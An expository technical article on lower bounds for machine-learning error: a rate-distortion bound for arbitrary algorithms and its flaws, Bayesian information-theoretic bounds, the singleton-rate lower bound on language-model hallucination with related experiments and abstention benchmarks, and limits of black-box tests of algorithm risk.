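The lower bounds for ridge, SGD and gradient descent on linear problems rely on explicit formulas for the fitted model, which most algorithms don't have. Sugiyama and Uchida propose a lower bound for any chosen algorithm, including randomized ones such as the training of a neural network. The bound assumes the algorithm gets the best possible training examples, so it also covers active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. They write that the bound identifies the limit of the error at a specific training-set size, "a result that upper bounds cannot provide". They derive it by treating learning as a form of data compression and adapting a theorem about compressing short messages.

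### Compressing a message of finite length

Lossy compression stores an approximate copy of a message in fewer bits than an exact copy needs. It underlies the JPEG and MPEG standards for images and video, as *Third-Order Asymptotics for Fixed-Length Lossy Compression of Discrete Memoryless Sources* (2026) notes. An encoder maps each message of k symbols to one of M possible codewords, and a decoder turns that codeword into an approximate copy of the message. The rate is log₂ M / k, the number of bits per symbol. The distortion is the error in the copy, such as the fraction of wrong symbols.

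With too few codewords, some messages must be decoded with too many errors. Suppose the message is ten flips of a fair coin, and the decoder may get at most one flip wrong. Each codeword decodes to one string of ten flips, which is close enough to 11 of the 1,024 possible messages (itself and the ten strings that differ from it in one flip). Covering 99 per cent of the messages therefore takes at least 93 codewords, or 0.65 bits per flip. For very long messages, the same error rate of one in ten takes only 0.53 bits per flip. This minimum, as a function of the allowed distortion τ, is the rate-distortion function R(τ).

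Kostina and Verdú (2011), in *Fixed-length lossy compression in the finite blocklength regime*, worked out how much more a short message costs. They require the distortion to stay within τ with probability at least 1 − ε, and they show that the minimum rate is approximately

R(τ) + √(V/k)·Q⁻¹(ε).

Q⁻¹(ε) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε, for example 1.645 for ε = 0.05. Some messages take more bits than others to describe within distortion τ, and the dispersion V is the variance of the number of bits needed for a single symbol.

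A message records 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 40 per cent of the time, and a code may get up to 11 per cent of the flips wrong. A typical message has 400 heads and needs about 471 bits. Because heads are rarer than tails, each extra head in place of a tail adds 0.585 bits. About one message in a hundred has 436 heads or more and needs at least 21 extra bits, so a code that succeeds 99 per cent of the time needs about 492 bits. The formula gives the same 21 bits, with V = 0.082 and Q⁻¹(0.01) = 2.33. For a fair coin, every message needs the same number of bits, so V = 0 and only a smaller extra term of about ½ log(k)/k bits per flip remains.

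The lower bound on the rate comes from an inequality that holds at every message length. With logarithms to base e, any code with M codewords exceeds the allowed distortion with probability at least

P(the message needs at least log M + γ nats) − e^(−γ), for every γ > 0.

Kostina and Verdú also prove that good codes exist. For the biased coin, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the minimum rate and find them fairly close except for very short messages. Sugiyama and Uchida adapt only the lower bound.

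### Training data as a codeword

Sugiyama and Uchida treat the training set as a codeword that describes the true relationship between inputs and labels, so that choosing examples corresponds to encoding and learning corresponds to decoding. The theorem requires a random message, but the true distribution is fixed. They therefore divide the inputs into regions, such as the cells of a grid, and draw k regions at random with replacement. The probability of drawing a region is the probability that a new input falls in it. A sampling strategy then picks n examples from the drawn regions, and the algorithm fits one model to all n examples.

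| Compression | Learning |
|---|---|
| Message of k symbols | k randomly drawn regions |
| Encoder | Sampling strategy |
| Codeword | Training set of n examples |
| Decoder | Learning algorithm |
| Rate, log₂ M / k | bn/k, if each example takes b bits |
| Distortion | Average error on the drawn regions |

In ordinary compression, both the encoder and the decoder are optimal. Here the decoder is the algorithm under study, and only the choice of training examples is optimal. If the algorithm always outputs 5, no choice of examples helps, so the required rate is infinite for any target error below the error of that constant output.

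The rate-distortion function now depends on the algorithm. Let U be a single drawn region and S the training set that the strategy picks from it. Sugiyama and Uchida define R(τ) as the smallest mutual information I(U;S) among all strategies that let the algorithm reach an average error of τ on U. They also define a bit requirement for each outcome, which is

(information that S gives about U) + λ × (error − τ).

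Here λ is the number of extra bits needed to lower the target error by one unit, so the second part converts a shortfall or surplus in accuracy into bits. The requirement has mean R(τ) and variance V.

### The two bounds

Suppose that the error on the drawn regions must be at most τ with probability at least 1 − ε. Sugiyama and Uchida prove that the number of examples n must satisfy

bn/k ≥ R(τ) + √(V/k)·Q⁻¹(ε) + Δₖ + O(log k / k).

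R(τ) is the minimum rate when the number of draws is unlimited. The dispersion term accounts for chance, since the k regions drawn may include many difficult ones. For k = 100, V = 1 and ε = 0.05, it is 0.1 × 1.645, or about 0.16 bits per draw. The total is about 16 bits, which is equivalent to two examples if each takes 8 bits, but to much less than one example if each is a photograph. Δₖ corrects for training one model on all the regions together. The remainder, O(log k / k), is at most a constant times log k / k in size, but the theorem does not give the constant.

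Solving for the error instead of the rate gives the bound behind their claim. Let D(R) be the inverse of R(τ), the lowest error that the algorithm can reach in the long run at rate R. The lowest error it can reach with k draws is at least

D(R) + |D′(R)| × (√(V/k)·Q⁻¹(ε) + Δₖ) + O(log k / k).

The slope D′(R) is the change in error per additional bit. If one more bit per draw would lower the long-run error by 0.1, a dispersion term of 0.16 bits adds 0.016 to the bound.

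### Overfitting and mismatch in the dispersion

Sugiyama and Uchida consider it a major advantage of their bound that V splits into two parts with separate meanings. The first, V_in, is the average variance of the bit requirement within a region, which can arise because the strategy may pick different examples and a randomized algorithm may return different models. They interpret V_in as overfitting. The second, V_bet, is the variance of the regions' average requirements. They interpret it as a mismatch between the task and the algorithm's inductive bias, or built-in assumptions.

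Suppose a linear model needs 10 bits on average in half of the regions, where the true relationship is straight, and 14 bits in the other half, where it is curved. Then V_bet = 4. If the requirement also has a standard deviation of 1 bit within each region, then V_in = 1 and V = 5. For k = 100 and ε = 0.05, including V_bet raises the dispersion term from 0.16 to 0.37.

However, V_bet would be zero if the model needed 14 bits in every region, even though the model would suit the task worse. V_bet therefore measures how uneven the mismatch is, and a uniform mismatch raises R(τ) instead. Sugiyama and Uchida apply their interpretation only to algorithms that suit some of the regions, and they acknowledge that verifying it is difficult.

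V_in is linked to uniform stability through one of its components, λ² times the variance of the error due to the choice of examples. For n random examples and an algorithm with uniform stability γ, that variance is at most nγ²/2. This follows from the Efron–Stein inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of independent variables by half the sum of the expected squared changes from replacing each variable. With n = 100 and γ = 0.01, the variance is at most 0.005. The link is loose because a large γ allows a large variance but does not imply one. The bound is also for random examples, so Sugiyama and Uchida have to assume that ideal examples cause less variation.

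That assumption makes the overfitting interpretation harder to apply. If the best strategy always picks the same examples from a given region and the algorithm is deterministic, the overfitting term V_in is zero. This can happen even for an algorithm that badly overfits random, noisy samples.

The link to mutual information is an identity. With W as the fitted model,

I(U;S) = I(S;W) + I(U;S|W) − I(S;W|U).

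I(S;W) has the same form as the quantity in Xu and Raginsky's upper bound on the generalization gap. I(U;S|W) is information about the region that the model does not retain, and I(S;W|U) is what the model retains about the particular training set beyond what the region explains. The left side of the identity depends only on the sampling strategy. For a fixed strategy, switching to an algorithm that memorizes more raises I(S;W), and changes in the other two terms cancel the increase exactly. The algorithm affects R(τ) only by determining which strategies reach the target error. The identity connects R(τ) with the older theory, but it does not show that more overfitting leads to a higher lower bound.

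### What the correction removes

The central limit theorem behind the dispersion term applies to sums of independent quantities. Sugiyama and Uchida therefore first analyse a scheme that fits a separate model to each drawn region, and then correct for the difference between that scheme and one model trained on everything. The correction is

Δₖ = μ/k − (3/2)·k^(−5/6)·(2v√V/φ)^(1/3).

Here μ is the average bit requirement of joint training minus that of separate training, and v is the variance of the difference. The symbol φ is the height of the standard normal curve at Q⁻¹(ε), about 0.103 for ε = 0.05. Sugiyama and Uchida expect μ to be negative for deep networks, which can apply what they learn in one region to others. They expect μ to be positive for a linear model on a curved problem, because separate straight lines fit better than one line.

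Separate training has an average requirement of kR(τ), so μ/k includes the term −R(τ), which cancels the first term of the bound. The sum R(τ) + μ/k is therefore the average requirement of joint training per draw, which would have to be calculated from scratch.

μ/k need not go to zero as k grows, although Sugiyama and Uchida think it likely does, in which case R(τ) would be the correct long-run limit. Suppose there are two equally likely regions and the correct label is always 0. The algorithm predicts the label it saw in training, or 1 if it has no data. A single example then gives zero error everywhere, so the required rate is at most b/k, which goes to zero. But R(τ) is defined for one region at a time, and any example from a region reveals which region it was, which provides 1 bit of information. For τ = 0.1, the training set can be empty at most a tenth of the time, so R(τ) = 0.9 bits.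 The true limit is zero, so μ/k has to approach −0.9 for the full bound to hold.

This example contradicts Sugiyama and Uchida's theorem that R(τ) is the long-run minimum rate for joint training. One step in their proof, which they justify only informally, assumes that a training set must carry information about each region where the model does well. This assumption fails whenever a model generalizes from one region to another. The theory remains sound for separate models, which few people train.

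The rest of Δₖ always lowers the bound. Once the regions are fixed, joint and separate training are independent runs, so v is at least k × V_in. Sugiyama and Uchida also show that v grows no faster than k². The table gives the deduction in bits per draw for the smallest possible v and for v = k², with ε = 0.05, V = 1 and V_in = 0.5.

| k | Dispersion term | Smallest possible deduction | Deduction if v = k² |
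|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.164 | 0.320 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.40 |

Even the smallest deduction is about twice the dispersion term. The ratio between them depends only on ε and on the share of V that comes from V_in, not on k or the size of V. For every ε below one half, the deduction is larger than the dispersion term once V_in makes up 7 per cent of V. Beyond that point, doubling both parts of V lowers the combined value of the two terms. The theorem as it stands therefore does not show that more overfitting means a higher minimum error.

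This may be a weakness of the proof rather than the idea. The deduction comes from a general inequality about variances, and a more careful argument might shrink it. Sugiyama and Uchida also give an alternative bound without the deduction. In that version, the correction is the minimum rate of joint training minus that of separate training. Since the minimum rate of joint training is the quantity the theorem is meant to bound, it appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a lower bound for separate training.

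The unstated constant in the remainder also matters at k = 100, where log k / k is 0.046 and a constant of −4 would cancel the dispersion term of 0.16. The proof uses a version of the central limit theorem whose error in probability is at least 6/√k, or 0.6 at k = 100. It also adds 1/√k, or 0.1, for another approximation. With both errors added to 0.05, Q⁻¹(0.05) becomes Q⁻¹(0.75) at best, and the dispersion term falls from 0.16 to −0.07. Sharper versions of the central limit theorem would reduce the loss, but 0.16 is still an approximation for large k and not a guaranteed minimum at k = 100. Kostina and Verdú avoid this problem for coin flips by calculating their bounds exactly at each length.

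### Ideal examples and random samples

Random sampling cannot beat the best strategy for choosing training data, so a lower bound for ideal data also holds for random data, but it can be extremely loose. For example, suppose an algorithm learns a threshold on the interval from 0 to 1 by placing it midway between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest input labelled 1. With 1,000 random examples, its expected error is at least about 0.0005, averaged over thresholds. Someone who knows the threshold can make the error as small as they like with two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above. The best strategy in Sugiyama and Uchida's bound can use this kind of knowledge, because they optimize it for one fixed true distribution. A lower bound that allows such a strategy cannot exceed the error the strategy achieves, so in this example it must be far below 0.0005.

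Ordinary random sampling takes one example from each drawn region, so k = n and the rate bn/k equals b for any training-set size. The leading term of the bound, D(b), is therefore the same for 100 examples as for a million. Only the correction terms, which depend on k and have unknown constants, change.

The theorem about error also requires the rate to equal R(τ) for some τ, and random sampling does not meet this condition if the regions do not overlap. R(τ) is mutual information about a region, so it cannot exceed the number of bits needed to name the region, which is 6.64 for 100 equally likely regions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 24,576 bits at 8 bits per colour value, so the theorem then applies only if the strategy uses at most one image per 3,700 draws. Making the regions smaller does not solve the problem, because even if every possible input is its own region, naming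 the region takes no more bits than the input does, and b also has to cover the label.

The bound on the number of examples is very weak for the same reason. With 100 regions and k = 100, the leading term is at most 664 bits, or 2.7 per cent of one image. The result also depends on how the analyst divides the inputs into regions, even though this choice has no effect on the algorithm. For example, R(τ) is zero with a single region. Sugiyama and Uchida say that the division is not unique and can be tailored to the purpose of the analysis.

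The error in the bound counts only the drawn regions, so it is not the population risk either. With 100 equally likely regions and 100 draws, 37 regions are never drawn on average. This definition excludes errors in those regions, whereas the classical lower bounds for all algorithms come entirely from inputs missing from the training set. The error in the bound and the population risk agree only as k goes to infinity.

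Sugiyama and Uchida show how to restrict the strategies to a more realistic class, such as pool-based active learning, in which the learner draws a pool of unlabelled examples at random and selects n of them for labelling. The bound keeps its form, with R(τ), V and Δₖ redefined for the class. The restriction addresses the objection about ideal data, but someone still has to find the best strategy in the class. If the class contains only one strategy, such as one random example per draw, no strategy in it exactly meets a target above that strategy's average error, so the theorem's assumptions fail for every such target.

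Sugiyama and Uchida do not evaluate the bound on any problem, real or artificial, in the main text or the appendices. In a section on limitations, they explain that the best strategy is unknown, which complicates numerical evaluation. R(τ), λ and V all depend on that strategy.

Sugiyama and Uchida's claim about upper bounds is correct, but other lower bounds also give a minimum error at a stated n, with explicit constants. Examples are Livni's theorem for gradient descent and the bounds for one-pass SGD in linear regression. The phrase "identifies the limit" is also too strong without a matching upper bound. Kostina and Verdú have both bounds for compression, but Sugiyama and Uchida have no upper bound for finite k. Their framework is better seen as a proposal about which quantities might determine an algorithm's minimum error. A good first test would be a calculation for a simple case, such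 as the sample mean.

### Rate-distortion bounds for Bayesian learners

Earlier work applied rate-distortion theory to learning in a way that does give numbers. In a Bayesian setting, the true parameters come from a known distribution, called the prior. The parameters are the message, and the training set is a random sample that nobody chooses. The algorithm is the decoder, and it may be the best possible one.

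Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank (2016), in *Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning*, derive lower bounds by comparing the information needed to describe the correct classifier with the information in the training set. Describing the classifier to within a given error takes a minimum number of nats. A training set of n examples provides a limited number, which typically grows like log n. An algorithm can't extract more information than the data contain, so if the data provide fewer nats than the description requires, no algorithm can reach that error on average over the prior.

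Estimating the mean of a Gaussian shows how precise this can be. Suppose the mean θ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and each example is θ plus independent noise with variance 1. The information that n examples give about θ is ½ log(1 + n) nats. By the standard formula for a Gaussian source, describing θ with R nats leaves a mean squared error of at least e^(−2R). Combining the two gives

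expected squared error ≥ 1/(1 + n).

For n = 100 the bound is 0.0099, slightly below the sample mean's excess risk of 0.01 because a Bayesian learner also uses the prior. The average of θ given the data has an error equal to the bound at every n, so the bound is tight. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) likewise proves matching upper and lower bounds on the rate-distortion function for a Gaussian mean, with a different measure of distortion.

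Nokleby and colleagues treat harder cases, in which the target is the whole function that gives the probability of each label for each input. They use the interpolation dimension, which is the smallest number of inputs at which one must know these probabilities to work out the entire function. Learning takes more examples when this dimension is larger. They calculate bounds for estimating a discrete distribution, for two kinds of classifier (a multinomial one, common in document classification, and a Gaussian one), and for a problem where perfect classification is possible. The bounds fall like 1/√n in the first three cases and like 1/n in the last. All four have the right order, and Nokleby and colleagues prove that two of them are tight up to constant factors.

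Because these bounds average over the prior, they are less pessimistic than worst-case bounds. They are also lower bounds on the worst-case error. But if the prior does not reasonably describe the problems the algorithm will be used on, the average error is a poor guide to the error on the problem at hand.

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies a learner that predicts each example before seeing it. Its error is measured by logarithmic loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. For the best Bayesian learner, the average excess loss over the first n predictions is exactly the information that the n examples give about the parameters, divided by n. For the Gaussian mean at n = 100, that is ½ log(101)/100, or 0.023 nats. The excess loss of the last prediction is lower, about 0.005 nats, because the average includes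 the early predictions.

For complicated models such as neural networks, the information is hard to calculate. Jeon and Van Roy bound it above and below using the rate-distortion function, which is often easier to estimate. They argue that this captures structure in the data that the VC dimension misses. Their example is a classification problem with d input coordinates where the label depends on only one of them. This problem should take fewer examples to learn than one where the label depends on all d, but a VC dimension analysis gives the same bound for both.

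Sugiyama and Uchida describe these earlier results as limited to optimal Bayesian learning, and contrast them with the flexibility of their own. A lower bound on the best learner's error also applies to every other algorithm, on average over the prior, but it can't be used to distinguish a good algorithm from a bad one. For example, the Gaussian bound of 0.0099 also holds for an algorithm that ignores its data, whose average error is at least 1.

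Some Bayesian work covers suboptimal learners. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) extends its error analysis from the optimal learner to arbitrary predictors in an appendix. Jeon and Van Roy study a learner whose prior wrongly assumes a network of limited width when the true network is infinitely wide. They find that the best allocation of a fixed computing budget keeps the number of parameters proportional to the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with what Hoffmann and colleagues measured in language models in 2022. In Lin and colleagues' linear model, however, n should grow like the square of the number of parameters when the eigenvalues fall like 1/i², so the best allocation depends on the assumptions about the data.

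## Language models and facts that appear once in training

The Bayesian bounds depend on a prior, and the bounds for linear regression depend on the spectrum of the inputs and the vector to be learned, none of which can simply be read off the training data. But for some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model, anyone with the training set can estimate a lower bound by counting. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied models after pretraining, when they have learned to predict a large body of text. They proved that the rate of false statements about certain facts is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The proof assumes that no pattern links the facts and that the model's probabilities match those of the training text.

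### Counting what the training set lacks

Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from a list of facts with unknown probabilities. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw is a fact absent from the training set. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of the n training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the training set.

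To see why this works, set one draw aside and compare it with the other n − 1. It is new to them exactly when its fact appears once in the whole set. Doing this for every draw gives the share of draws that were new, and any draw is as good a stand-in for the next one as any other. The expected share therefore equals the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. If fact i has probability pᵢ, both are

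Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1).

One more draw lowers the expected missing mass by at most 1/n. The estimate is also reliable for a single training set. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound from earlier work, which implies that the estimate at n = 1,000,000 is within about 0.005 of the missing mass with 95 per cent probability, for any distribution.

When n draws are made from a million equally likely facts, the share of draws whose fact appears exactly once is close to e^(−n/1,000,000). This is about 37 per cent after a million draws and 5 per cent after three million. After three million draws, about 149,000 facts have appeared exactly once, which is 15 per cent of the facts but 5 per cent of the draws.

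The decline is much slower if many facts are rare. If there are infinitely many facts and the i-th most common has probability proportional to i^(−1.1), the share is 32 per cent after a million draws and still 29 per cent after three million. It falls in proportion to n^(−1/11), so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data.

### A theorem about arbitrary facts

Kalai and Vempala's original theorem covered models that produce statements without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". In their setting, each prompt, such as a question about someone's birthday, has a fixed set of possible answers. Each answer in the set is equally likely to be the correct one, independently of all other prompts. Each training example pairs a random prompt with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

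A prompt is a singleton if exactly one training example answers it. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by n. The error rate, err, is the probability that the trained model gives a false answer to a new prompt from the same distribution. It is a population risk, with a loss of 1 for a false answer and 0 for a correct answer or "I don't know".

For every algorithm, with probability at least 99 per cent over the correct answers and the training set,

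err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ.

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance variation, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the other direction, some efficient algorithm with δ = 0 satisfies, again with probability at least 99 per cent,

err ≤ sr − sr/(E′ + 1) + 13/√n,

where E′ is the largest number of wrong answers. This algorithm memorizes every answer in the training set. For any other prompt, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random.

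The table applies both bounds to birthdays, assuming that δ = 0 and that the training text always gives an answer.

| | n = 1 million | n = 3 million | n = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A million equally likely facts** | | | |
| Singleton rate | 0.368 | 0.050 | about 0 |
| Lower bound | 0.244 | none | none |
| Upper bound | 0.380 | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| **Power law with exponent 1.1** | | | |
| Singleton rate | 0.318 | 0.288 | 0.210 |
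| Lower bound | 0.195 | 0.211 | 0.189 |
| Upper bound | 0.331 | 0.295 | 0.210 |

At three million draws from the equally likely facts, the lower bound is vacuous because the chance term alone is 0.07. The bound is also vacuous below about 8,000 examples, even if every prompt is a singleton. With 100 million draws from the power law, the two bounds are only 0.02 apart.

The 2023 theorem has a much smaller chance term, about 0.006 at a million draws. But at 99 per cent confidence it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. For birthdays this is 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves no positive lower bound. The theorem is better suited to statements with very many false alternatives, such as citations.

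### From judging answers to giving them

The proof turns the language model into a classifier. The classifier marks an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. Its test set is half correct responses from the training distribution and half wrong answers picked uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − 2/E − δ.

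If the classifier marks a wrong answer valid, the model produces that answer with a probability above 1/E when given its prompt, but the answer makes up at most 1/(2E) of the test cases for that prompt. The answer therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The proof needs calibration to handle correct responses that the classifier marks invalid. Let q be their total probability in the training distribution, so that they add q/2 to the misclassification rate. Because δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to responses marked valid, the model must give a total probability of at least q − δ to responses marked invalid. At most two of these per prompt are acceptable, the correct answer and "I don't know", and each has a probability of at most 1/E. False answers therefore have a total probability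 of at least q − δ − 2/E.

If a prompt has no answer in the training set, its correct answer is independent of everything the algorithm saw, so it can be treated as if drawn after training, like the labels of unseen inputs in the classical proof. If the classifier marks a fraction v of the possible answers valid, it rejects the correct one with probability 1 − v and accepts a random wrong one with probability v. These two error rates average to one half for any v, so such prompts contribute half their total probability to the classifier's error. Doubling that contribution gives their total probability, called the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

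### Calibration and abstention

A model that memorizes its training answers and responds "I don't know" to every other prompt never makes a false statement. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. With a million equally likely birthdays and a million draws, the model gives all its probability to responses marked valid. The training distribution gives those responses only 63 per cent, and the other 37 per cent goes to birthdays the model never saw. The difference, δ, is therefore 0.37, which puts the lower bound below zero. A model can thus avoid false statements, but the theorem rules out doing so while matching how often the training text gives an answer.

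Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining naturally makes δ small. The usual training loss is the average of −log(probability) over the text. Multiplying the probabilities of all responses marked valid by a factor s, then rescaling so that the total stays 1, changes this loss. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude exactly δ, so if δ is not zero, a small adjustment to s would lower the loss.

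This argument is about the loss on new text, but training directly lowers the loss on the training set. In the version without prompts, a model that only repeats its training examples, each at its training frequency, has the lowest possible training loss. It makes no false statements but is miscalibrated by the missing mass. The argument therefore applies better to a model trained for one pass, or stopped at its lowest held-out loss, than to one trained until it has memorized its data.

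Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, bound the rate of false statements without assuming calibration, using the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If at most a million statements are true and a trillion are absent from the training data, then with 99 per cent confidence at least 99.99 per cent of that probability falls on false statements. Calibration matters to the proof only because it forces the model to produce unseen statements.

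Calibration is hard to measure on a real model because Kalai and Vempala define it for whole pieces of information, which can be phrased in very many ways. They concede that measuring it is intractable for many models. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This finding fits the theory, but choosing among four answers is a much simpler task than stating a fact.

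### Where the count misleads

The Good–Turing estimate needs independent draws, but developers routinely remove duplicates from training text, which breaks that independence. Suppose someone draws a million times from a million equally likely facts and then deletes every repeat. About 632,000 facts remain, each appearing once, so the measured singleton rate is 100 per cent, while the missing mass is still 37 per cent. Copying the whole dataset would reduce the singleton rate to zero, again without changing the missing mass. Singletons should therefore be counted before such processing, and by fact rather than by document, since different documents can state the same fact.

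The prompts also have to come from the training distribution. If people ask about obscure subjects more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate could be higher than the singleton rate suggests.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee a low error rate either. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear several times, for example on publishers' sites and authors' pages, and invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reply that this does not contradict a lower bound, and suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that the singleton rate cannot be used to predict the error rate without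 evidence that other causes of error are small.

The assumption that no pattern links the facts excludes any fact a model could work out. For example, a model can correctly produce the statement 572 < 120,523 without having seen it. Many other facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala give the example of what people ate for lunch, which is arbitrary for some people but easy to predict for those who eat the same meal every day. Their 2023 theorem allows some variation in how likely the unseen statements are to be true, but its correction term grows with that variation and soon makes the bound vacuous.

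### Experiments with the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, were the first to test the relationship. They trained simple models on sets of 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and the models predicted each item from the one before it. Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated to raise the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent, and the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50 per cent.

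The slope is only half what one might expect from the singleton rate alone, but the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate in the experiments. The exact coefficients varied a great deal between models and datasets, so the paper treats the bound as a qualitative guide.

They also tried to lower the error rate by making calibration worse. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40 per cent without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. Because the singleton rate of the original data stayed the same, this result supports the role of calibration in the theory more directly than the straight line does.

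Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) relax the assumption that no pattern links the facts in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They suppose that the training data make some unseen statements plausible, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the plausible statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of true to false ones then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α and β are both one half, the model produces on average one true statement, or discovery, for every false one. A higher singleton rate allows more discoveries and more false statements.

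They tested this by training two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 12 billion parameters, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 database snapshot, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, both models recovered more of the September 2025 formulas. On held-out formulas from the 2024 snapshot, the larger model produced more correct unseen formulas and more false ones than the smaller model.

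With three or five passes over the data in the second stage of training, calibration error rose with the singleton rate, and a higher singleton rate no longer led to more discoveries. The theory predicts this if miscalibration cancels the effect of the singletons. But the experiment tests only the general relationship, not the size of the bound. A singleton here was a set of chemical elements that appeared once, not a single formula. Uzunoglu and colleagues also built the training sets to have chosen singleton rates, so the sets were not independent draws.

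### Later training and retrieval

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. This can work despite the lower bound, because later training can make a model abstain more often and so increase δ. Kalai and colleagues partly blame the remaining errors on how people grade models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than abstaining and sometimes scores better.

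Retrieval lets a model look up text before it answers. If it searches sources outside the training set, it can find facts that the training set lacks, and the bound no longer applies to them. Searching only the training text cannot supply facts missing from it, but can help with references that the model learned poorly. When a search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards a guess.

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues measured how many correct answers models lose by abstaining, using four leading models from 2025 and 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the model abstained. The table gives the rates of correct and false answers, with the false rates calculated from the published scores.

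| Model | Correct, no check | False, no check | Correct, with check | False, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the false answers for three of the models and one third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. These figures show that a model's rate of false statements depends heavily on when it abstains, which the singleton rate does not determine. They do not test the singleton bound, because nobody counted how often each fact appeared in the training text.

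Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions state the penalty for a false answer. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. When the questions stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models abstained more often, but without the check they still scored below zero, which is less than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to every question.

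## An algorithm that can only be studied by running it

For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, no theorem gives a useful lower bound, so the only option is to run the algorithm and measure the result. This works very well for evaluating a single fitted model, but it reveals much less about the algorithm that produced the model or what that algorithm would do with more data.

Suppose an algorithm trains on 10,000 examples, and the resulting model makes 100 errors on 1,000 held-out test items. The items played no part in training, so each one is an independent trial in which the model errs with probability equal to its population risk. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or about 0.0095, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval that bounds the risk from both sides, from about 8.1 to 11.9 per cent. The interval is valid for any algorithm, provided the test items are independent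 draws from the right distribution.

### One model and the algorithm behind it

The algorithm risk at n = 10,000 is an average over all training sets of that size, so the lower end of that interval is not a lower bound on it. The algorithm might produce a perfect model from 95 per cent of training sets and a model with a risk of 10 per cent from the rest. Its algorithm risk would then be 0.5 per cent. One run in twenty would look like the observed one, so the test result does not rule out this possibility at 95 per cent confidence. More test items would not help, because they would only make the measurement of the same model more precise.

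Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that researchers often treat evaluating an algorithm and evaluating a fitted model as the same question. For example, a paper might support the claim that logistic regression performs well on a problem by testing a single fitted model. That test is right for someone who plans to use that model, but not for someone who proposes a new algorithm for others to train on their own data.

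Further training runs on separate data do give information about the algorithm. Let r be the algorithm risk, and let e₁, …, eₘ be the test errors of m models with separate training and test sets. The test errors are independent and each has mean r, so their product has mean rᵐ. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative is 20 or more times its mean at most one time in twenty. With 95 per cent confidence, therefore,

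r ≥ (e₁ × e₂ × … × eₘ / 20)^(1/m).

The same argument applied to the accuracies, 1 − e, gives an upper bound. The table shows both bounds for n = 10,000 when each model makes 100 errors on its own set of 1,000 test items.

| Independent runs | Examples needed | Lower bound on algorithm risk | Upper bound on algorithm risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 44,000 | 4.7% | 57% |
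| 20 | 220,000 | 8.6% | 23% |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 9.7% | 13% |

Dividing 50,000 examples into five separate training sets of 10,000 would leave none for testing, so in practice there are four runs. The lower bound improves faster than the upper bound because the risk is small. A rare model with very high error can raise an average error of 10 per cent a great deal, while a rare perfect model can lower it only a little.

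### The limit on black-box tests

Luo and Barber proved that, without further assumptions, none of the many ways statisticians reuse data can do much better than using each example only once.

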